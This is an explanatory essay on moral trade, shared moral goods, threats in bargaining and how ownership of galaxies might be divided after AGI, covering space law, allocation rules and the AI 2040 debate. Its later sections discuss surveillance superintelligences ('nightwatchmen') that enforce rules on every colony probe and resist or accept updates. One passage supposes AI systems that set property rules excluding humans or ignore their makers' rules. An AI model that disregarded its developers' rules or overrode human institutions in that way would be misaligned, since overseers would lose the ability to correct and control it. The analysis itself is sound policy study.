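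Distance also doesn't help when people care about what others do anywhere. A reader of the essay mentioned one person who thinks wild nature is full of suffering and another who considers life under AI management a kind of torture. The author answered that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about the total amount, so they would care more about distant galaxies than about Earth. But then they would also want no wild nature in those galaxies, which someone else might want to fill with forests.

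The same difficulty affects a dispute about AI. A participant in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, contrasts people who think a great future must stay recognisably human with people who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. The participant thinks the two groups might be able to trade. They could if the first group wanted only to keep a human region around Earth, but trade would be much harder if that group considered every galaxy without human values a loss.

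### Trading between moral views

Now suppose both sides have linear values, and each wants as much as possible of a different thing. Moving the border between their territories gives one side exactly as many galaxies as it takes from the other, so it can't benefit both. They can still both gain by changing what they do with the galaxies they have.

This would be a moral trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines the term as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a little about global poverty, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor but thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

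People who oppose each other's goals can still trade. Ord imagines two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to charity, one to a charity that campaigns for gun control and the other to a charity that campaigns against it. Their donations would roughly cancel out. If both think highly of Oxfam, they can give it the $2,000 instead.

The parties have to trust each other in two ways. Victoria needs to know that Paul has given up meat, which she could check. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have done so without the deal, and Paul himself may not be sure of that. Ord thinks contract law can help with broken promises but not with this second problem. The second problem would be smaller for AI systems whose plans others could inspect, provided they couldn't change those plans before the inspection.

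Two owners of galaxies could make the equivalent trade by building what Forethought calls a hybrid good, which serves both sets of values at once. Suppose one owner wants pleasure and the other wants freedom. Without a trade, the first would build a galaxy of pure bliss and the second a galaxy of perfectly free people. They could instead agree to populate both galaxies with people who are very happy and very free.

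Suppose two owners have one galaxy each, and both turn their galaxies into hybrids worth a fraction q of an ideal galaxy by either owner's standards. Each owner goes from having 1 to having 2q, so the trade helps both if q is more than one half. It can at most double what each has, because q cannot exceed 1. With 100 owners, a hundredfold gain is possible in principle, but it would require a design that is nearly perfect by 100 different standards.

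People with similar values may gain the least from trading with each other. Forethought gives the example of two people who want spiritual worship but disagree about which god deserves it, and a third who cares mostly about the environment. Either believer could trade with the environmentalist, perhaps by worshipping in unspoiled places. The two believers have little to offer each other, because neither sees any value in a temple to the wrong god. If the best use of a galaxy is as specific as Forethought expects, most pairs of people with linear views would also have little to trade.

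### Paying for what everyone values a little

Much larger gains are possible if people share some values. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves or with a shared good, such as happy civilisations. Everyone has linear values, cares 1,000 times as much about copies of themselves as about the same amount of the shared good, and doesn't care about copies of anyone else.

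Suppose a million people each control one galaxy. Each person values a galaxy of the shared good at 1 point and a galaxy of copies of themselves at 1,000 points. Without an agreement, everyone makes copies and gets 1,000 points. If they all agree to build the shared good instead, there are a million galaxies of it, and each person gets a million points. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, although they have given up the thing they cared about most.

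The deal works whenever the number of people is larger than the ratio between the two values. If everyone cared a billion times as much about their own copies, a million people would do better to keep making those copies. Forethought guesses that ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and that ratios of a few billion are somewhat plausible.

A second example adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each has the utility function

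u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^-12)g,

where x is what a person spends on their own needs, y is what they spend on copies, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. A dollar spent on copies always adds 0.025. A dollar spent on the shared good adds only 5 × 10^-12, unless the other people all spend a dollar too, in which case it adds 0.05.

| Who decides | Own needs | Copies | Shared good |
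|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

This suggests that how much people care about the shared good may matter less than it seems, as long as they care a little and can act together. But what the shared good is matters a great deal. Forethought points out that people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to fund something with no value.

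### Why people would try not to pay

In the example with a million galaxies, each person would do even better by making copies while everyone else built the shared good. They would lose 1 point from the shared good and gain 1,000 from the copies. This is true whatever the others do, so everyone has a reason to break the agreement, but if they all do, nobody gets the thousandfold gain. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

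One solution is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Nobody could then benefit from the deal without contributing to it, but a single refusal would cancel it. If each of a million people had a one in 100,000 chance of refusing by mistake, the chance of everyone signing would be about 0.005 percent.

A contract could instead take effect once 90 percent of people had signed. Some people could then refuse without blocking it, but people could also hope that enough others would sign without them. Forethought modelled the case where everyone decides independently and has the same chance of signing. With 1,000 people who valued the shared good 1 percent as much as copies, the contract had a 33 percent chance of taking effect. With 100 million people who valued it 0.001 percent as much, the chance was 0.001 percent, even though each person would have paid $1 for a benefit worth $900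 to them.

Better technology might not solve this. Superintelligent AI could make contracts easy to write and hard to break, but it could also help people change their own values. If the organisers asked only those who cared about the shared good to contribute, someone could avoid contributing by making themselves stop caring. The organisers could announce that they would ask everyone who had ever cared, but people might change their values before the announcement. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof, by the economists Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Takehiko Yamato, that some kinds of voluntary scheme can't guarantee that everyone will contribute. The proof covers only schemes with a single round, so a scheme in which people could see who had contributed in earlier rounds might do better.

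Governments already deal with free riders by taxing them. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. In these examples, a dictator spends everything beyond their own needs on copies because they have nobody to make the deal with. A million independent owners do the same if they can't make each other pay.

Taxation takes money from people who don't value what the majority has chosen, and the government that collects it could also forbid what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to present bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as bans on some of the best experiences money can buy. A future majority might ban hedonium in every galaxy, even those its members would never visit. A constitution could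 protect minorities from this, but whoever wrote it would have to decide which uses of a galaxy were too harmful to protect.

### Preferences for which the deal fails

The case for spreading power depends on whether people would spend more on moral goals if that spending did more good. Some people may spend a fixed share of their resources on these goals regardless. If they give 5 percent to charity now, they would still give 5 percent after a deal that made each dollar do a million times as much good. Forethought thinks this describes many people today, who rarely give much more when they learn that some charities are far more effective than they had believed. A deal would not persuade such people to spend more on the shared good, and spreading power would make no difference either.

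With other preferences, spreading power reduces what people spend on the shared good. Suppose each person wants one unit of resources for themselves and has no private use for more. They also care slightly about the shared good, but so little that they wouldn't give up any of that unit, even as part of a deal with everyone else. If there are 2 million units, a dictator takes one and spends 1,999,999 on the shared good, while a million people with equal shares take one each and spend only the remaining million on it.

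People might also prefer a deal with a smaller group. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a nationalist who values resources spent on copies at 1 per unit, on the nation at 0.01, and on a good that everyone shares at 0.0001. The nation has a billion like-minded members, and the world has 10 billion people. To the nationalist, a deal within the nation is worth 10 million (0.01 times a billion), while a deal with the whole world is worth a million (0.0001 times 10 billion). The nationalist would therefore choose the national deal, and the universe might be divided among large groups with nothing to offer each other.

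### Cooperating with people nobody can meet

Evidential cooperation in large worlds is a proposal for jointly providing shared goods with agents we could never contact. Suppose the universe is so large that it contains vast numbers of people, aliens and AI systems who reason much as you do. If you decide to contribute to a shared good, that is evidence that many of them will too. According to evidential decision theory, you should take this evidence into account, because you should choose the act that would be the best news about the world.

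The potential gain depends on how many of these agents share your moral values compared with how many share your private ones. If the first group is a billion times as large, moving a dollar from private goods to the shared good is evidence of a billion times as much spending on things you care about. Even a weak correlation might be enough, since a 1 percent correlation with a billion agents counts for about as much as a perfect correlation with 10 million. Forethought points out that free riding would no longer be worthwhile, because keeping your own resources would be evidence that the others were keeping theirs. For the same reason, even a dictator would have grounds to contribute.

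Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They think people should consider only what their acts cause, and nothing you do can affect someone in a region that no signal from you will ever reach. They compare the proposal to avoiding cigarettes in a world where smoking is harmless but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Smoking would be evidence that you have the gene, but abstaining wouldn't remove it. Evidential decision theorists reply that agents who follow their theory can expect to end up in worlds with far more of what they value. Philosophers have argued about such cases for more than half a century without agreeing. The proposal also requires that these distant agents exist and that their decisions resemble ours. Forethought's authors disagree about how large the gain would be.

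### When bargaining rewards threats

Under Nash's rule, the result depends on what would happen without a deal, so one side can gain by making that outcome worse for the other. Suppose Alice and Bob both have linear values and would both get 0 without a deal. They divide the resources equally. But suppose Alice first commits herself to creating something Bob hates if the talks fail, which would leave Bob with −0.5 and Alice with −0.1. If a is Alice's share, the rule now maximises

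(a + 0.1)(1 − a + 0.5),

which gives a = 0.7. Alice gets 70 percent of the resources instead of half, without having to carry out her threat.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, which he would not think after an ordinary moral trade.

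The line between trade and threats isn't always clear. Ord mentions someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord thinks such behaviour could destroy much of the benefit of moral trade but would be unlikely to make it harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if their offers were making things worse. This is less reassuring about threats, since Alice can threaten Bob whether or not he has ever offered to pay.

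Deals over shared goods could make some threats easier, because a group that has agreed on what it values has also shown what all its members would hate to lose. Forethought doesn't expect this to leave such groups worse off overall, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering would bear most of the risk and get less of the benefit.

The greatest danger is that somebody carries out a threat. If the worst use of a joule did 100 times as much harm as the best use did good, spending 1 percent of resources on carrying out threats would cancel all the good that the other 99 percent could do. Forethought concludes that if people could prevent threats, trade would probably lead to a future at least half as good as the best one on most of the moral views it considers, with linear views as the main exception. If even a small share of resources went to carrying out threats, the future would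 lose most of its value on many of the other views as well. People with good values might also refuse to make threats, and so lose resources to people who did.

Laws against threats are one possible remedy, but Forethought isn't sure everyone would accept them or that they would last. People who expected to gain from threats would have a reason to oppose such laws. A victim could instead commit to never giving in, so that no one would gain by threatening them. But if Alice has already committed to carrying out her threat and Bob has committed to refusing, they make no deal and the animals suffer. Technology that made promises unbreakable would help both Alice and Bob make these commitments.

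In 2018, Tobias Baumann, who studies how to reduce future suffering, suggested another approach called surrogate goals. Bob could build his AI to object to something harmless, such as a statue of a particular shape, as strongly as it objects to cruelty. Someone extorting resources from the AI could then threaten to build the statue, and no animal would suffer if they carried out the threat. But the AI would have to give in to threats about statues at least as readily as to threats about animals, or Alice would have no reason to change her target. It would also have to keep objecting to the statue after it understood why Bob had built it that way.

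## Who would own the stars, and when should that be decided?

Before people can trade galaxies, they need a way to decide who owns them. The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) calls it and its companion treaties the backbone of international space law.

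### What present law settles

The treaty lets every country explore and use outer space but forbids them to appropriate any part of it, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. It also covers companies indirectly. As *Influencing United Nations Space Governance* explains, each country must authorise and supervise the private actors registered under its jurisdiction.

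The treaty doesn't specify who owns material that someone extracts. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets US citizens own, use and sell what they extract from an asteroid or another body in space, although the United States claims no sovereignty over the body itself. Similarly, the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones", areas where visitors should coordinate with whoever is already working there. More than 50 countries have now signed the accords, but Russia and China have not.

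Owning the ore without owning the ground makes sense for a small mine, but much less sense for a plan like Armstrong and Sandberg's, in which machines take Mercury apart. A company that extracted the whole planet would own all of it without claiming any of the ground. Sunlight has even less protection, because collecting it looks like the ordinary use of space that the treaty allows.

The Outer Space Treaty is not limited to the solar system, so it presumably also forbids countries from claiming the Andromeda galaxy. But no body enforces it, any member can leave with a year's notice, and its drafters did not have in mind AI systems outside any government's control. The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further and declares resources in space the common heritage of mankind, but it covers only the solar system, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

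Even the existing rules are in dispute. The Blaze's *Trump's space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go* argues that the United States should withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty so that Americans can secure territory. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) argues for defending the treaty because it protects one of humanity's few remaining commons. In *Why current space race could turn fatal*, Steer suggests reading it as a constitution, which states lasting principles and leaves the detailed rules to later agreements. On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed that Americans have a right to settle the solar system under US law. Dinner reported in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026) that the proclamation gave no orders to any agency.

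### Who gains from each way of dividing

The table compares five rules governments could use to divide the 20 billion reachable galaxies among the 8 billion people now alive. The auction figures are based on people bidding in proportion to their wealth. The richest tenth of people own about three quarters of the world's wealth, and the poorest half own about 2 percent.

| Rule | Who does best | Galaxies per person |
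|---|---|---|
| First arrival | Whoever first has working probes and enough power to launch them | Possibly all 20 billion to one group |
| Auction | The rich | About 19 in the richest tenth, 0.1 in the poorest half |
| Equal shares per person | Most people, compared with an auction | 2.5 |
| Equal shares per country | Citizens of small countries | About 10,000 in Tuvalu, 0.07 in India |
| Holding in common | Whoever controls the governing body | None |

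If nobody agrees on how to divide the stars, they go by default to whoever arrives first. Something similar is already happening near Earth. According to Common Dreams' *The Orbital Enclosure*, in November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to put up to a million data-centre satellites in low orbit, about 80 times the number of active satellites there now. The article is a hostile opinion piece, and a licence to use an orbit is not ownership. But other countries will have to plan around satellites they had no vote on.

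A lead in the solar system could also decide who gets everything beyond it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that grabbing unowned resources within the solar system could let one country or company turn a temporary technological advantage into permanent superiority. Suppose two companies each double their space industry every year, and one starts ten years earlier. The leader is always 1,024 times as large, so when they run out of sunlight to capture, it holds 99.9 percent of it. If sunlight were unlimited, the second company would reach any given size ten years after the first.

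Equal shares per person seem fairer, but someone has to decide who counts as a person. If digital people qualify, anyone who can copy themselves can collect more shares. Limiting shares to people alive on a certain date would prevent this, but it would leave out everyone born or created later. Equal shares per country would avoid that problem, but Tuvalu would get more than 100,000 times as much per person as India.

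Holding the galaxies in common would postpone deciding who owns them, but someone would still have to decide who may use them. The law of the sea offers one method. Deep-sea minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and a company that wants to mine them may have to propose a site big enough for two mines. The International Seabed Authority then chooses which half to reserve, mainly for developing countries. This gives the company a reason to make the halves equally valuable, just as a child has a reason to cut a cake evenly when someone else will choose first. The method works for the seabed because everyone wants roughly the same metals. Two groups that want different things from a galaxy might both do better if each chose its own part.

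An auction's effects depend partly on who gets the money. If everyone receives an equal part of the proceeds, an auction is much like giving everyone an equal share of the galaxies and letting them sell it. Either way, people would have to put a price on a galaxy long before anyone could use one. The world's total wealth is roughly $500 trillion. If buyers spent 1 percent of it on all 20 billion galaxies, the average price would be $250 per galaxy. A poor farmer could then sell his share of 2.5 galaxies for $625, a sale he might welcome but his descendants might regret for billions of years.

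### Wealth held before AGI

That possibility is central to a dispute over the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and then delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe how people might then divide the universe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the team moved this material out of the main text because they worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

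*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, says the epilogue distributes claims broadly and then lets people sell them. The rich buy other people's galaxies with assets on Earth, so wealth from before AGI determines who owns much of space. Everyone else is rich by 2026 standards but permanently poorer than the buyers. The critic would be grateful for a future this good but objects to treating this permanent inequality as acceptable.

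*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* argues that unequal ownership of the stars would mean inequality in years of life, not luxuries. A person soon has all the mansion rooms they can use, but someone with a thousand galaxies could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The poorer person would die a thousand times sooner because of how people happened to divide wealth in the decade AGI arrived.

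The size of these lifetimes makes the objection harder to judge. All the light that a galaxy of 100 billion Sun-like stars will ever emit, if someone could store it, would run one emulation at 29 watts for about 10^46 years. A person who wanted no more life after that would lose nothing by missing out on a lifetime a thousand times longer. A person with linear values would lose a great deal, though mainly because they would have fewer galaxies to do good with.

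A more immediate worry is how people would behave before AGI arrives. If they expect to keep forever whatever they hold when it arrives, they have a reason to acquire as much as possible and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. According to the critic, the AI Futures Project also sees this danger and says in the supplement that people who expect resources to be divided by bargaining power will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

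The supplement already suggests some partial remedies. One is a waiting period before people can sell their claims, though the supplement calls this somewhat paternalistic. Another is to release the resources gradually, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. A third is to reserve 10 percent for people who had behaved altruistically. The critic doubts this last idea would help much, because frightened people save for themselves and others would learn to look altruistic.

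The critic would ban all sales of space resources, loans secured on those resources, and thousand-year leases. Many countries likewise forbid people to sell their organs, and US law stops people from signing away most pension rights. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and let them sell the vouchers. Many sold cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. But a ban would also stop trades that both sides want, including some that would give utilitarians distant galaxies and everyone else a better life nearby. A long waiting period would prevent fewer of these trades and still protect people from selling before they understood what they had.

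The critic also proposes allocating only the space within 1,000 light years now, and leaving each further shell of 1,000 light years to later competitions or civic processes. Probes travelling close to the speed of light would take about a thousand years to cross a shell, so there would be one decision every thousand years or so. The first shell contains roughly ten million stars, far less than a billionth of what is reachable, whereas the supplement's first 10 percent would be about two billion galaxies. The critic's plan would therefore leave nearly everything undecided, but people who did well in the first round could use their wealth to influence the next. One commenter argued that they would do this even by legal means, by paying for laws that favoured them.

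### Would anyone honour the claims?

All this assumes that a claim to a galaxy would still hold after superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that wealth would survive and that people's relative wealth would stop changing. Once AI does all the work, including starting new businesses, nobody can become rich by working. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return. Someone with $10 million and someone with $10,000 might both become a million times richer, but the first would still have a thousand times as much.

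*On Owning Galaxies*, an essay from January 2026, argues that there is no reason to expect this. AI systems might develop property rules among themselves that leave humans out. An AI that cared about humanity's interests might not want to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Dos Capital*, compares relying on human legal titles to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

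A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* agrees that property might not survive but thinks it could, because companies currently train AI to follow a written specification, not to pursue the moral good and redistribute everything. An AI that kept following its specification might well respect property because its developers expected it to. The two sides are partly discussing different AIs. Yudkowsky's point applies to an AI that doesn't care about its makers' rules, and no allocation made today would matter to such an AI.

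The Institute for Law & AI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a historical case for keeping present institutions. Marx correctly saw that industry was concentrating wealth and pushing wages down, and concluded that only radically changing the system would help. But countries with property rights, free contracts and democratic government adapted, and wages today are far higher than in his time. Those countries, however, needed their workers, who could strike, and their citizens, who could refuse to fight. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once human labour no longer matters economically or militarily. The history is therefore weaker evidence about a world where AI does the work.

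### An enforcer on every probe

Claims to distant galaxies would also be hard to enforce, even if everyone accepted them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a case in which an aggressor conquers a galaxy that somebody already owns. The neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. By the time any punishment arrived, the aggressor could have enjoyed the galaxy for longer than humans have existed.

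If defenders had the advantage, conquest would be less of a danger, but whoever controlled a single star system could still harm everyone else. They might use up resources in a race for unclaimed space, or create enormous suffering. If physics allows it, they might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical shift of space to a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

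With so many star systems, even very unlikely failures would happen. If each of 4 × 10^20 systems had a one-in-a-billion chance of ever failing, about 400 billion would fail. To keep the chance of any failure below 1 percent, each system's risk would have to be below about 2.5 × 10^-23.

Forethought's solution develops a suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement. Every probe would carry a superintelligence called a nightwatchman, after Robert Nozick's term for a state limited to protecting people and property and enforcing contracts. The nightwatchman would stay stronger than anyone in the colony, monitor large industrial sites and any new superintelligence, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself aboard. It would stop the colony from seizing other people's property, endangering the universe or creating astronomical suffering, and otherwise leave people to govern themselves.

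A nightwatchman might also make long-distance agreements possible. Suppose Earl on Earth runs hedonium for Andy in Andromeda, and Andy promises to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl will run hedonium for more than two million years before he can find out. With a nightwatchman in Andromeda to inspect Andy's computers, neither would have to trust the other. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen might also collect taxes to fund shared goods.

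A bad set of rules would be very hard to correct. Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the nightwatchmen, for example after a universal vote or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. But updates can't travel faster than light. By Ord's figures, a signal sent a billion years from now could reach only about 80 percent of the galaxies that a signal sent today could reach. If people on Earth took that long to notice a mistake, they could never correct it in the other 20 percent. The most distant colonies also couldn't vote, because their messages would never reach home.

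If the nightwatchmen accept updates too easily, an attacker could change the rules for their own benefit, but if they accept almost none, a mistake will last. In a comment on an essay about space governance, Parrack suggests a middle course that would "softly lock-in" definitions of catastrophe and tyranny, which later generations could amend.

Identical nightwatchmen would share any flaws. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 percent chance that every colony has a flawed nightwatchman. With ten independent designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, there is almost no chance that all are flawed, but nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one is. Ten designs are safer if the flaw would make nightwatchmen abuse their own colonies, but one design is safer against vacuum decay, because a single flawed nightwatchman could let somebody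 destroy everything.

Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules. No one can give such a guarantee for any AI today. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies so far that a disaster in one could no longer spread to others. Most lives might come after that, so relatively few people would live under surveillance, but nothing would then prevent a colony from creating suffering.

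### What waiting would cost

Good rules take time to work out, and probes launched before then would carry whatever rules their builders had thought of. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) estimates how many potential lives would be lost by delaying settlement. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, has 10^13 stars, that each could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 people at once. If each lived for a century, that many potential lives would be lost with every century of delay. Bostrom gives this as about 10^29 lives a second, though the division comes out nearer 3 × 10^28. Even with only biological humans, ten billion around each star, he puts the loss at about 10^14 potential lives a second.

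Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about launching as soon as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a small fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction wastes all of them. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

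The argument changes for people who think that only those already alive matter. About 60 million people die each year, and some of them might have lived much longer with technology that superintelligence could invent. Bostrom accepts that speed is more important on this view, though extinction would also kill everyone already alive. Waiting to divide the galaxies would harm existing people much less than delaying superintelligence, because a civilisation could cure diseases at home while it decided what to do elsewhere.

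A thousand-year delay would lose remarkably few galaxies. About one in five billion passes out of reach each year, so the loss is

1,000 × 1/(5 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^-7,

or 0.00002 percent of the total. That is between 3,000 and 4,000 galaxies out of 20 billion.

The risk of disaster during the wait matters far more than the lost galaxies. Ord estimates natural risk at one in 10,000 per century, so ten centuries would bring a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost. Human conflict could pose a much greater risk. At a risk of 1 percent per century, civilisation would have a 90 percent chance of surviving the thousand years. If the future would otherwise be 10 percent as good as the best feasible one, waiting would then be worthwhile only if it raised that figure to more than about 11 percent. Settling the solar system during the wait might lower the risk without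 giving anyone ownership of other stars.

### The long reflection and rules that expire

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, works out what it wants before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. Ord and MacAskill have advocated it. Most people would go on with their lives, and the period might last for centuries. A delay of a thousand years would put so few galaxies out of reach that a civilisation that really was safe could spend that long on questions such as whether digital minds are conscious.

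Even a safe civilisation might not reach the right answer. If its schools or AI advisers discourage some views, a longer discussion may only entrench the others. People also need to be able to experiment, since nobody can learn how a new kind of society works just by debating it. Allowing small, reversible experiments near home would help, but whoever decided which experiments were reversible would have a great deal of power.

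Governments would have to make some rules much sooner, to stop anyone from claiming the asteroids or launching probes in the meantime. They could give those rules expiry dates, so that people who knew more would have to decide again. SpaceX's satellite licence, for example, lasts 15 years. An interim treaty could let companies use some solar resources for a fixed period, limit each country's share, and forbid launches to other stars. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows that countries can set aside the question of ownership. Seven countries had already claimed parts of Antarctica. The treaty neither recognises nor cancels their claims, but it forbids new ones while it is in force.

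An expiry date doesn't ensure a better decision later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and it still recognises only the original five nuclear powers. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. If a ban on claiming stars simply lapsed, countries would spend its last years preparing to launch as soon as it ended. It would be safer to keep the ban until enough countries agreed on a replacement, but let any rights that companies had gained under it expire. Even this arrangement would favour countries that liked the ban, because they could block a replacement.

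### Making everyone wait

A ban on launches has to stop every launch, because one probe can copy itself. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, launching a single fission probe takes about 5 × 10^20 joules, roughly the energy humanity now uses in a year. A country that used a thousand times as much energy as humanity does now could supply that much in less than half a day. Other countries might easily see the launcher, but they would need to inspect it before it was ready and be willing to destroy it.

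*AI 2040* offers a plan for enforcing a pause on Earth, although it concerns computer chips. The United States and China would trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5 percent, and that a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is long enough for a deal of ten or twenty years but not for a reflection lasting centuries. In the scenario, fully aligned AI systems eventually take over preventing coups and wars, which could make a longer wait possible. Those systems would also be close to a dominant institution before the reflection had begun.

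Delay would probably favour whoever was in power when it started. The governments and companies that held most of the computing power would run the inspections and help choose the AI advisers. A rule that let them keep growing on Earth while nobody could claim anything in space might preserve their lead even if they launched no probes. Countries with less power might still prefer delay to a rule that gave the stars to whoever arrived first, since that would leave them with nothing, but they would have good reason to demand limits on growth and a share in the inspections.

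A rival close to launching has less reason to agree to a ban. It might think the ban is a trick to let others catch up, or it might have values that make it enjoy the race. The best time for an agreement is before anyone knows who will lead, because each country can then see a ban as insurance against losing. But that is also when governments are least likely to think the ownership of galaxies deserves their attention.

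Rules written before AGI might not last. Carson Ezell, who was planning research on space governance, accepted that specific regulations written at the time would probably not matter much after AGI, but expected parts of the framework to survive and thought the values of leading space powers would become very important. In *Space governance*, 80,000 Hours likewise says early foundations could be enormously valuable if they influence how people govern space in the long run. It estimated that fewer than five people were studying the subject with that aim.

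An early rule is more likely to last if the people who later gain power have already promised to follow it and would lose a lot by breaking that promise. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone launch a probe before an agreement existed. The systems could keep refusing even after the treaty that inspired this training had ended, so developers would need to decide in advance whose agreement would end the refusal.
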